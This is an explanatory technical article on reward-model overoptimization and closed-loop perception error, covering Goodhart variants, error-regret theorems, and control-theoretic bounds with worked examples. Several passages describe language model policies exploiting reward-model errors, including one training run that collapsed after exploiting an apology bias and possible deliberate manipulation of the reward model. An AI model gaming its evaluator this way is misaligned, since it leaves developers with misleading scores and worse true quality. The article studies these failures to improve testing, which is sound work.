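# How optimization drives systems toward states where learned sensors and evaluators are wrong

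## How optimization finds the errors of a learned sensor or evaluator

Engineers increasingly fit the measuring parts of a system to data instead of writing them by hand. A learned sensor is a neural network that turns raw readings, such as camera pixels, into a quantity the rest of the system needs, such as a position. A learned evaluator is a network that rates behavior, for instance by scoring how good an answer is. Developers usually test both by measuring their errors on data held back from training. These errors predict later errors fairly well as long as later inputs resemble the held-back data.

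Once something acts on the network's output, the network's inputs often stop resembling the ones it was tested on. A steering command moves the car, so the next image comes from a different place. Statisticians call any difference between the inputs in testing and in use a distribution shift. Here the system's own actions cause a closed-loop distribution shift, and an error too rare to notice in testing can become common.

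### A car and a language model

Take a car that keeps its lane with a dashboard camera, the example Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, use to motivate their work. The car's state is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment, here its position and velocity. The steering system has no direct access to those numbers. It has an image, and a perception map, which is a learned function from images to estimates of the state. The estimate is off by some amount e:

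estimated position = true position + e

A controller is a rule that turns the estimates so far into an action, here a steering command. The car moves, the camera takes its next picture from the new spot, and the perception map produces a new estimate with a new error. The error e at one moment therefore helps determine where the car will be at the next, and so what the next error will be. Dean and colleagues model the error as growing with the distance to the nearest state in the training data. For example, a network fitted to images from the middle of the lane has little relevant training data for when the car is halfway onto the shoulder.

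In the other loop, the policy is a language model, a trained network that chooses an answer to each prompt. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then adjust the policy to raise the reward model's score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is supposed to measure is the true reward.

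Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, study two ways to raise a reward model's score. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the weights stay fixed, and the system keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the policy. The loop is harder to spot here than in the car. The reward model was trained on answers from an early policy, and it now scores answers from a policy that its own scores have reshaped.

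How far has the policy moved? The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the starting policy π₀ to the optimized policy π:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If a policy always gives one answer that its starting version gave 1% of the time, it has moved log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from that version. For best-of-n sampling, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of log n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

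Developers often subtract a multiple of this KL divergence from the reward during training, to keep the policy near answers on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a form in which training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β holds the policy closer to its start. But KL divergence is only a rough measure of optimization. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can increase it through changes unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a comparable effect, so comparing KL values across methods is misleading.

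### Drift and selection on error

Both loops can end up at inputs where the learned component is wrong, but for different reasons. Comparing what each system optimizes is the quickest way to see the difference.

In the setup of Dean and colleagues, the controller's cost depends on the car's true state and the steering effort, with no separate term for perception error. A perception error pushes the car off its line, as a gust of wind would. The images then become less familiar, the next estimate gets worse, and the car may move further off. In this kind of drift, the error does not lower the controller's cost and normally raises it.

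*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) derives the loss for a neural network that assists a stabilizing controller. If the network's parameters are slightly wrong, the system settles into a trajectory slightly different from the ideal one. Near an equilibrium, the extra loss grows with the square of that displacement, so displacement in any direction increases the loss. Lippi became interested in the problem through experiments with robots and exoskeletons, where networks that had performed well offline did worse in the control loop and needed continued learning to recover.

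The language model's proxy reward is U = X + Z, where X is the true quality of an answer and Z is the reward model's error on it. Training raises U, and a point of error adds as much to U as a point of quality. Training therefore also selects on error, which moves the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

The same thing happens in KL-penalized training. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(U/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this exponential tilting and notes that it can amplify errors in the learned reward. Since exp(U/β) equals exp(X/β) times exp(Z/β), an answer that the reward model overrates by one point gets the same boost as one that really is one point better.

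Drift and selection can each occur in both robots and chatbots. Suppose developers train the car's steering by reinforcement learning and compute the reward from the camera, with a point for every moment at which the estimated position is the center of the lane. If the perception map wrongly reports "centered" on a stretch of shoulder, driving there earns full reward, and training will favor it. A language model's style can also drift during training into text unlike anything the reward model learned from, without gaining from the reward model's errors there. The test for selection on error is whether the optimized quantity rises when the true state or quality stays fixed and the error grows in the direction that makes it look better.

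The distinction matters because better control reduces drift, while more capable optimization makes selection on error worse, since a wider search finds larger errors. A controller that reacts less to perception error keeps the car closer to familiar states, where the error is smaller. Dean and colleagues base a guarantee on this observation, and in their simulations the ordinary controllers, designed without it, took the car outside the states covered by the training data.

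Optimization also changes which errors matter. An error in a state the car never reaches does no harm, so an engineer dealing with drift can focus on bounding the error in a region around the car's path. A policy under selection pressure has no fixed path. If it can produce an overrated answer at all, optimization tends to make that answer more likely, however rare it was in the test data. The direction of an evaluator's error also matters, whereas a car's position error can be as dangerous to the left as to the right. Overrating an answer draws the policy toward the evaluator's mistake, while underrating some good answers wastes them without having that effect.

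### The best of 1,000

A small example shows how much error a system can pick up by selecting answers with an evaluator that has no obvious flaw. A policy writes 1,000 answers to a prompt. Each answer's true quality X and the evaluator's error Z on that answer are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The evaluator scores each answer X + Z, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. This evaluator would look decent on a held-out test, because its average error is zero and its scores have a correlation of about 0.71 with true quality.

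Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, according to the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, with n = 1,000. The winning score therefore averages about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6.

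X and Z have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given total. The winner's total of 4.6 is therefore about 2.3 quality and 2.3 error, on average. The evaluator is unbiased over the 1,000 answers, but it overrates the winner, which is the only answer used, by more than two standard deviations on average.

The split is the same in smaller searches. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists expected maxima of 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. Multiplying each by √2 and halving it gives the first two rows below.

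| Candidates | Expected winning score | True quality | Evaluator's error | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 5.9 |

A hundred times as many candidates roughly doubles the true quality of the winner. It doubles the overestimate too.

Gao and colleagues prove the general version. If X and Z are independent and normal, the expected true quality of an answer with score s is

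E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

A candidate's expected quality above the average is the amount by which its score exceeds the average score, multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If quality and error have equal variances, that share is one half. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the share drops to one fifth, and the best of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of about 7.2 but an expected true quality of only 1.4. The worse evaluator gives its winner a higher score, so a high winning score alone is not evidence that the evaluator is good.

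The ratio applies to tilted training as well as best-of-n sampling. If X and Z are normal, multiplying probabilities by exp(U/β) raises average quality by Var(X)/β and average error by Var(Z)/β. When both variances are 1 and β is about 0.44, each average is 2.3, the same as for the best of 1,000 samples.

In this model, harder optimization never lowers expected true quality. The share Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) is a fixed number above zero, so every extra point of score adds the same positive fraction of a point of expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of proxy failure to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. Anyone who knows the two variances can shrink the score by the formula to get the expected quality. In the example, the correction doesn't change the winner, because shrinking every score by the same factor keeps them in the same order.

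Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true reward rise and then fall in their experiments, so their reward models must have violated at least one of the assumptions. They may have violated the assumption that quality and error are independent, the assumption about the shape of the error distribution, or both.

Dependence alone turns out to do little damage as long as everything stays normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let quality and error have a covariance c and assume that quality varies more than error. At high scores, expected quality then grows in proportion to the score, with the factor

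(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

which is positive under their assumption. More generally, its sign is the sign of the ordinary correlation between score and quality. An evaluator that fails in this way would already have failed a routine held-out test. Majka and El-Mhamdi do find something odd at the top of the range, which they call the benign Goodhart's law: among the highest-scoring candidates, the correlation between score and quality shrinks toward zero, even as the average quality of those candidates keeps rising. The score gets the system into excellent company and then can barely rank the company.

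The shape of the error's distribution matters much more. Very large values are far rarer in a normal distribution, which has thin tails, than in a heavy-tailed one. Kwa and colleagues consider candidates whose score exceeds some threshold, and let the threshold rise. If the error is independent of quality but has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of these candidates first rises, then falls back to the average of the unselected population. At a modest threshold, a good answer is still a likely explanation for a high score, but at an extreme one, a single enormous error is far more likely.

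Heavy-tailed errors can do more harm when they depend on true quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst answers, and true quality drops to its lowest possible value. True quality can also decline as the score rises when the errors are independent of it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

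Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with thin tails. This suggests that the models' errors are thin-tailed too, but doesn't establish it. They also think that independence probably fails in practice.

### Four Goodhart effects

This general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

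The best-of-1,000 example shows regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. A plain lane-keeping loop doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't choose positions based on how good their estimates look. The effect would appear if a planner compared several routes by a learned estimate of clearance and took the route with the largest estimate.

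In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal differs from the one in the data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy then pads its answers past the point of usefulness. (In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies give very long answers when a short one would have been better.) Manheim and Garrabrant mention a sensor example, wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can tolerate. The case of the camera on the shoulder of the road is similar, although the car gets there by drift rather than selection.

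*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. Held-out data can be used to estimate the variance of the noise, but they contain little or no information about regions they never covered. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason the true reward fell in their experiments.

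Causal Goodhart occurs when a system acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, suppose informative answers tend to be long, and people prefer them for the information. A reward model that uses length as a cue will then also reward answers that are longer but no more informative.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a well-studied relative of this effect in the control loop. A network learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its camera images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network itself drives, it fails to brake because the light only comes on after it brakes. The network is imitating rather than gaming a score, but it makes the same causal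 mistake. Held-out recordings cannot expose the mistake because a human controlled the brakes in all of them.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the pattern in the video game Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. The network with this extra information predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. They also cite earlier work by other researchers on simulated driving, in which a policy given the car's past trajectory did better on held-out data than one without it, but averaged about 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts vary widely, but the policy given the past trajectory also did worse on distance driven and human interventions.

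Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In the language-model loop, the second agent would be the policy itself, if it deliberately manipulated the reward model. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to do this and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models became capable of it. The car's loop contains no such agent, though someone outside it could paint false lane markings.

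## Measuring error where the optimized system will go

The average error on held-out data can be tiny for a component that fails completely under optimization.

### One wrong answer in 1,000

Suppose a policy has 1,000 possible answers to a prompt and gives each equally often. An evaluator scores 999 of them correctly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is worthless. On a random sample of the policy's answers, the evaluator's expected error rate is 0.1%. A policy that maximizes the score always gives the worthless answer, so the evaluator's error rate on that policy's answers is 100%.

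Weaker optimization gives intermediate results. Best-of-n sampling picks the worthless answer whenever it is among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1% for 10 candidates, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000.

A bigger test set doesn't solve the problem. A tester needs about 3,000 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing the worthless one at least once. Even then, the evaluator would look 99.9% accurate, because average accuracy weights each error by how common it was before optimization.

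*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case in a training run. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this pattern, and training collapsed.

Two reward models can also have the same accuracy and lead to very different policies. Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reward model reverses the order of the worst half of the answers and ranks everything else correctly. Another does the same to the best half. Each misorders only the pairs in which both answers come from the reversed half. These are a quarter of all random pairs, so both models have 75% accuracy on pairs. As optimization gets stronger, the policy trained on the first model approaches a quality of 1, while the policy trained on the second approaches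 only 0.5, the starting average, because that model scores the median answer highest.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze reward models of this kind and find that errors in scoring the best answers largely determine the outcome as the KL divergence grows. In their calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly still brought the policy close to the optimum at moderate KL.

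Best-of-n sampling depends on the top of the range in a similar way. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that accuracy on pairs determines whether a second candidate helps, while the highest scores of wrong answers determine what happens with many candidates. For example, if both kinds of score are normally distributed, with right answers scoring 1.5 points higher on average and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the evaluator prefers the right answer in about 80% of pairs. But by the paper's approximation, the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at about 90 candidates.

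### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough test error can in principle rule such cases out, but that any error limit fixed in advance leaves room for failure. They measure failure by regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has a low expected error on its data distribution but the policy that optimizes it has high regret. A data distribution is safe, for a given error limit and regret limit, if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy within the regret limit.

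The positive result covers any distribution that gives every possible state and action some probability. Each such distribution is safe if the limit on average error is low enough. An error anywhere raises the average, so as the average goes to zero, the learned reward approaches the true reward everywhere.

But the required limit shrinks with the probability of the rarest input. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the average error must be below about 0.1% of the score's range to guarantee that no worthless answer outscores a perfect one. A language model writing 100 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts. The rarest therefore has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, which makes the limit too small for anyone to measure whether the average error is below it.

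The negative result assumes a fixed error limit. A data distribution is unsafe if the states and actions that some bad policy uses have a total probability below that limit. A reward model can then give those inputs top scores, be right about everything else, and still pass the test.

Lukas Fluri's summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* illustrates this with a chatbot. Developers train a reward model to penalize harmful answers, but a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some styles will hardly appear in the training data, so the reward model can score harmful answers in one of them too highly while barely increasing its measured error.

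Broader data may not be enough either. Suppose the error limit is 0.1% and there are 1,001 harmful styles that don't overlap. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so whatever data the developers collect, at least one style makes up less than 0.1% of it, and no safe distribution exists.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when the policy is held near its starting point. With the usual KL penalty, data from the starting policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that that policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

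The exponential tilt from the previous section shows why. If all other answers score the same, an answer with starting probability p becomes as likely as all the others together once the evaluator overrates it by about β log(1/p). This adds p · β log(1/p) to the evaluator's average test error. For a one-in-a-thousand answer, the overrating is 6.9β and the added error is 0.0069β. For a one-in-a-million answer, they are 13.8β and 0.000014β. The rarer answer needs twice the overrating but adds about 1/500 as much to the test error, so it is much harder to detect there.

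When scores have a fixed range M, a penalty protects against very rare errors, because even the largest possible overrating cannot make up for a starting probability far below exp(−M/β). But the penalty also keeps the system from reaching equally rare good answers.

### From the worst case to practice

A distribution counts as unsafe in these theorems if even one reward model within the error limit leads to a bad policy. A low test error alone therefore cannot show that a reward model is safe to optimize. However, the theorems don't give the probability that training will produce such a bad reward model. As Fluri notes in the summary, deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and it is an open question how many real failures come from reward models that have low test error but lead to bad policies.

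The theorems also concern policies that fully optimize the learned reward, and real training may stop long before it finds a rare overrated answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models. An answer's effect on each training step is proportional to its current probability, so an answer the policy almost never gives has little influence, however much the reward model overrates it. The paper proves, for a simplified class of policies, that training on a flawed reward stays close to training on the true one if the misjudged answers are improbable enough at the start.

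For this protection to apply, an answer's probability must be below a threshold that, in the proof, shrinks exponentially as training goes on. The 1-in-1,000 answer would probably not be protected, because a run that samples 100,000 answers would draw it about 100 times even if its probability never rose.

Experiments suggest that a reward model's held-out accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of a policy optimized against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different ones. The relationship was stronger for best-of-n sampling than for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged in PPO. These reward models had a different base model from the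 policy or were trained on different prompts.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It stayed that low even when they stopped counting errors that should be harmless according to their theory. (They used another reward model to stand in for true quality, so these correlations have some error of their own.)

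Self-driving research has a version of the same problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the average distance between a planned path and a recorded human path has no reliable correlation with how well the planner drives. A product of three other offline measures, for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and making progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores. That result comes from only eight driving methods, but it suggests that an offline test can be useful if it measures the errors that matter.

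### A protein search that left its data behind

To measure error along an optimizer's path, researchers have to find out the truth about the inputs it proposes, including many that are useless for any other purpose. Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond the training set* for AAV, a virus that gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. They wanted variants of its shell protein that deliver the material more efficiently.

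The team trained one network to predict delivery and another to predict packaging (whether the protein would form a shell with the genetic material inside). A search algorithm then altered a stretch of 63 amino acids to raise the predicted delivery, keeping only sequences that the second network predicted would package. The search ran for 15 rounds from each of 9 starting sequences. The team made and measured about 5,000 of the resulting sequences, taken from every round.

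Predicted delivery rose along the search path, as it should. The delivery network had a low squared error on randomly held-out data, but its error grew sharply as the search went on. In the later rounds, most of the sequences did not package, although the packaging network had predicted that all of them would. The search could gain from errors in either network, because overestimates of delivery raised its objective and overestimates of packaging let through sequences that would not package.

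To detect the shift without new lab work, Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the original training sequences from the designed ones. Let ρ be its estimated probability that a sequence is a design. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both kinds, then

ρ / (1 − ρ)

estimates how many times more common the sequence is among designs than in the training data. A ρ of 0.9, for example, means nine times more common. This score rose steadily over the rounds, along with the prediction error. A more familiar warning sign, the disagreement among several separately trained networks, did not track the shift well. One possible reason is that networks with the same training data make similar mistakes far away from it.

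The classifier's score also helped with choosing sequences. The team discarded sequences above a cutoff, then picked the 100 with the highest predicted delivery. The best sequence picked was consistently closer to the best in the whole dataset when the team filtered by the classifier's score than when it filtered by network disagreement. At several cutoffs, the 100 sequences picked using the classifier's score included the best in the dataset.

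But the classifier detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors, and a real improvement may also be unfamiliar. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a learned model ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. Their upper bound on this error grows with the distance between the best designs and the data, and they conclude that at large distances no method limited to existing data is reliable. A growing upper bound doesn't prove that actual errors grow, but in their experiment on a standard test function, the ranking error did rise with distance, even for their own method. When the best designs are far from the data, the only remedy is to measure some new designs.

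### Finding the perception errors that matter

A plain control loop can drift into states where its perception map is wrong, even though nothing in it searches for high scores. Its designers need to know which errors, in which states, lead to harm. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calculates this with a Markov decision process. In such a model, an agent takes an action in some state, incurs a penalty, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The controller would normally be the agent, but the paper holds the controller fixed and treats the perception error as the action.

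The calculation goes as follows:

1. In each state s, an assumed error distribution supplies a perception error ε. Engineers can fit this distribution to an existing perception map or base it on what they know about the sensor.
2. The controller acts on the estimate s + ε, and the system moves to its next state.
3. Working backward from the end of an episode, a computer finds the distribution of future costs that follows each error in each state. The risk ρ(s, ε) is the mean of that distribution or, for a more cautious estimate, the mean of its worst part.

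A state's weight is then the difference in risk between the worst error and no error:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

The weight w(s) is high in states where good perception can change the outcome, and zero in states where a crash is already certain. Engineers sample training images in proportion to w(s).

They can also add the risk to the training loss, so that the remaining errors tend to be in the safer direction. If a pendulum tilts to the right, a perception map that exaggerates the tilt still makes the controller push it back, while a map that shows the pendulum as upright leads to no push.

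Corso and colleagues first tried the weighting on such a pendulum, using only 50 training examples. With uniformly chosen examples, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 152 out of 500 time steps. With weighted examples and the best setting for how cautious the risk estimate should be, it stayed up for all 500 steps in each of five trials. At the other settings, it stayed up for an average of 273 to 438 steps.

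Their main experiment simulated an aircraft with a detector that finds other aircraft in camera images and a controller that orders it to climb or descend. The highest weights went to states with just enough time left to avoid a collision. The team trained each detector on 10,000 images and tested it in 1,000 encounters. Every encounter would end in a near-collision, defined as coming within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically, if the aircraft took no action. Training on weighted images led to 33% fewer near-collisions than training on uniformly sampled ones. Adding the risk term to the loss brought the reduction to 37%.

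They also gave the detectors a conventional test on 1,000 images with uniformly placed aircraft. The original detector found 38% of the aircraft, and 78% of its detections were correct. The one with weighted training data found 39%, and 77% of its detections were correct. This test alone would have shown no meaningful difference between the two.

Corso and colleagues say that their method has no safety guarantee. It also assumes that the perception error depends only on the current state, which excludes perception systems that combine estimates over time. The risk values hold for one controller, and changing a planner's settings can itself make misdetections more common.

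*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies a related idea while the car is driving. The system tests how the planner would react to hypothetical objects and uses the result to decide where to run its object detector. On 155 simulated routes, it missed the fewest necessary braking episodes and caused the fewest unnecessary hard-braking events of the perception systems compared. The experiment measured braking behavior, not overall safety.

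### A test procedure

**Choosing the states or outputs to test.** Testers can check an evaluator by running the optimizer at several strengths, such as best of 10, 100 and 1,000, and labeling the answers it selects. This takes far fewer labels than random sampling. In the 1-in-1,000 case, testers need to label about 3,000 random answers for a 95% chance of finding the worthless one. Labeling the winners of three best-of-1,000 searches gives the same chance with three labels. The evaluator still has to score 3,000 answers, but that usually costs much less than 3,000 human judgments.

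If a full reinforcement learning run is too expensive, developers can use the method in *PoEM* (2026) to combine policies they have already trained on other rewards and predict the policy the run would produce. The predictions are less dependable for rewards that the existing policies don't cover well.

For a perception map, testers can run the whole loop in a simulator, record the states it visits, and add states with a high risk weight. They can then use a classifier like the one in the protein study to distinguish the test inputs from those the optimized system produces. If it separates them easily, the test is measuring error on the wrong inputs.

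**Measuring this error requires ground truth that doesn't depend on the evaluator.** The protein team used lab measurements, and a simulator provides every aircraft's true position. For language models, testers can run the code that a model writes or have experts check its claims. A second reward model trained on the same human comparisons is a poor check because it may have learned the same mistakes. The original raters can also be a poor check if the reward model learned its mistake from them.

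**Testers should report error separately** for ordinary inputs, for inputs selected at each strength of optimization, and for each known kind of failure. A single figure can hide large differences between these. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot reward model scored 0.850 at separating successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.539 at separating successes from cases in which the robot handled the wrong object. The same error rate can also matter more in one region than in another. In the driving model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a given probability of perception failure does more harm on the open road than at intersections when the car is going fast, but more harm at intersections when it is going slowly.

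Error reports are more useful when they grade errors by consequence. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. By this measure, 70% to 84% of the missed objects posed no danger, so a raw count of misses greatly overstates the risk. The grading also makes errors, since about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path.

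An error report should also include the direction of the errors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a detector that places a truck farther away than it is, which is more dangerous than placing it too close. Similarly, a report on an evaluator should include how often it overrates the answers that optimization selects and how much true quality is lost each time.

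## Keeping a control loop inside the region where its perception works

Engineers who know where a perception map is accurate can choose a controller that keeps the system there, instead of trying to make the map accurate everywhere. Dean and colleagues worked out when this is possible. Their theorem assumes that only the perception is unknown and that the dynamics are linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the controller's action and an outside disturbance.

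### Two bounds that limit each other

The perception bound describes how the map gets worse away from its training data. Let d be the system's largest distance from the training data during a run, and e its largest perception error. The error is at most R₀ at the training states themselves and grows by at most S (the slope) per unit of distance, out to some radius r:

e ≤ R₀ + S·d  (for d ≤ r)

The loop bound describes how far errors push the system. Even with perfect measurements, disturbances and the planned route would take it some distance n from the training data. Perception errors add to this, multiplied by the loop's gain G:

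d ≤ n + G·e

The gain G is the largest deviation that perception errors of size 1 or less can cause, however they vary over time. Dean and colleagues design their controllers with system level synthesis, a method that optimizes the loop's responses to errors and disturbances and then derives a controller that produces them. This lets them include an upper limit on G in the optimization.

Substituting the perception bound into the loop bound gives

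d ≤ n + G·(R₀ + S·d)

and solving for d gives

d ≤ (n + G·R₀) / (1 − S·G)

provided that S·G is below 1. A deviation of 1 m can add S meters of error, which can add S·G meters of deviation. If S·G is 0.6, these additions shrink on each trip around the loop (0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and so on) and have a finite sum. If S·G is 1 or more, the two bounds put no limit on the deviation.

The system must also stay within the radius r, because the perception bound doesn't apply beyond it. This requires

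n + G·(R₀ + S·r) ≤ r

The term in brackets is the largest error possible anywhere within the radius. The condition therefore means that even the worst error inside the region can't push the system out of it. Solving for the gain gives the theorem's condition:

G ≤ (r − n) / (R₀ + S·r)

The perception bound assumes that the system stays within r, which is also what the theorem is meant to prove. The argument is not circular, because a perception error affects only later states. If the system has stayed within r so far, its errors have stayed within the perception bound, so the next state is also within r. The same reasoning then applies to each later step.

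Substituting the loop bound into the perception bound instead gives a limit on the error:

e ≤ (R₀ + S·n) / (1 − S·G)

The formula printed in the paper has n where this one has S·n, but the steps of the paper's own proof lead to S·n.

### A vehicle that drifts off its line

Suppose a vehicle's offset from its line grows by 20% per time step unless it steers, and the controller steers back by K times the estimated offset:

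next offset = 1.2 · offset − K · (offset + error)

All the training images come from the line. The perception error there is at most 0.1 m (R₀), and it grows by at most 0.5 m per meter of offset (S) up to 2 m from the line (r). The vehicle starts 0.4 m off the line. With perfect perception, both controllers below would only shrink this offset, so n is 0.4 m.

A 1 m error at one step shifts the next offset by K meters, and that shift is then multiplied by 1.2 − K at each step. For K between 0.2 and 1.2, such shifts add up to a gain of K / (K − 0.2), which is 1.2 for K = 1.2 and 1.8 for K = 0.45. Gentler steering (smaller K) has a larger gain because each error's effect lasts longer.

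With a gain of 1.2, the offset stays below (0.4 + 0.12) / (1 − 0.6) = 1.3 m and the error stays below (0.1 + 0.2) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75 m. The two limits are consistent, because at an offset of 1.3 m the error is at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.75 m, and an error of 0.75 m allows an offset of at most 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.75 = 1.3 m.

The printed formula would give an error limit of 1.25 m, which is correct but loose. With a slope above 1, that limit would be too low. For example, with a slope of 2, a gain of 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the proof allows errors of up to 2.25 m, but the printed formula still gives 1.25 m.

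With a gain of 1.8, S·G is 0.9, which is still below 1. But the limit on the offset is now (0.4 + 0.18) / (1 − 0.9) = 5.8 m, and the perception bound holds only within 2 m, so the guarantee is lost. The largest gain that keeps the guarantee is 1.6 / 1.1, or about 1.45.

The vehicle can stay in the region even without the guarantee. A direct calculation for K = 0.45 shows that the worst errors would take this vehicle no farther than 1.8 m. The theorem adds the starting offset to the full effect of the errors, even though the offset has died away by the time the errors build up. But if a steady crosswind added 0.1 m per step, n would also be 0.4 m, and the worst errors would push the vehicle past 2 m.

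| Change to the example | Largest gain that keeps the guarantee |
|---|---|
| None | 1.45 |
| No error at the training states (R₀ = 0) | 1.60 |
| Half the slope (S = 0.25) | 2.67 |
| Twice the radius (r = 4 m) | 1.71 |
| Larger planned deviation (n = 1 m) | 0.91 |

Halving the slope, the rate at which error grows away from the training states, nearly doubles the permitted gain, while removing all error at those states barely raises it. A perception map that fits its training data slightly worse may therefore be better for control if its error grows more slowly away from those data.

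No controller can meet the requirement in the last row, because none can get this vehicle's gain below 1.2. Errors of up to 1 m can hide a 1 m offset, and the hidden offset grows to 1.2 m in one step.

### What the guarantee costs

Dividing the condition by r turns it into a budget:

G·(S + R₀/r) + n/r ≤ 1

In the example, a gain of 1.2 uses 0.66 of the budget. That leaves 0.34 for n/r, so the planned deviation can be at most 0.68 m.

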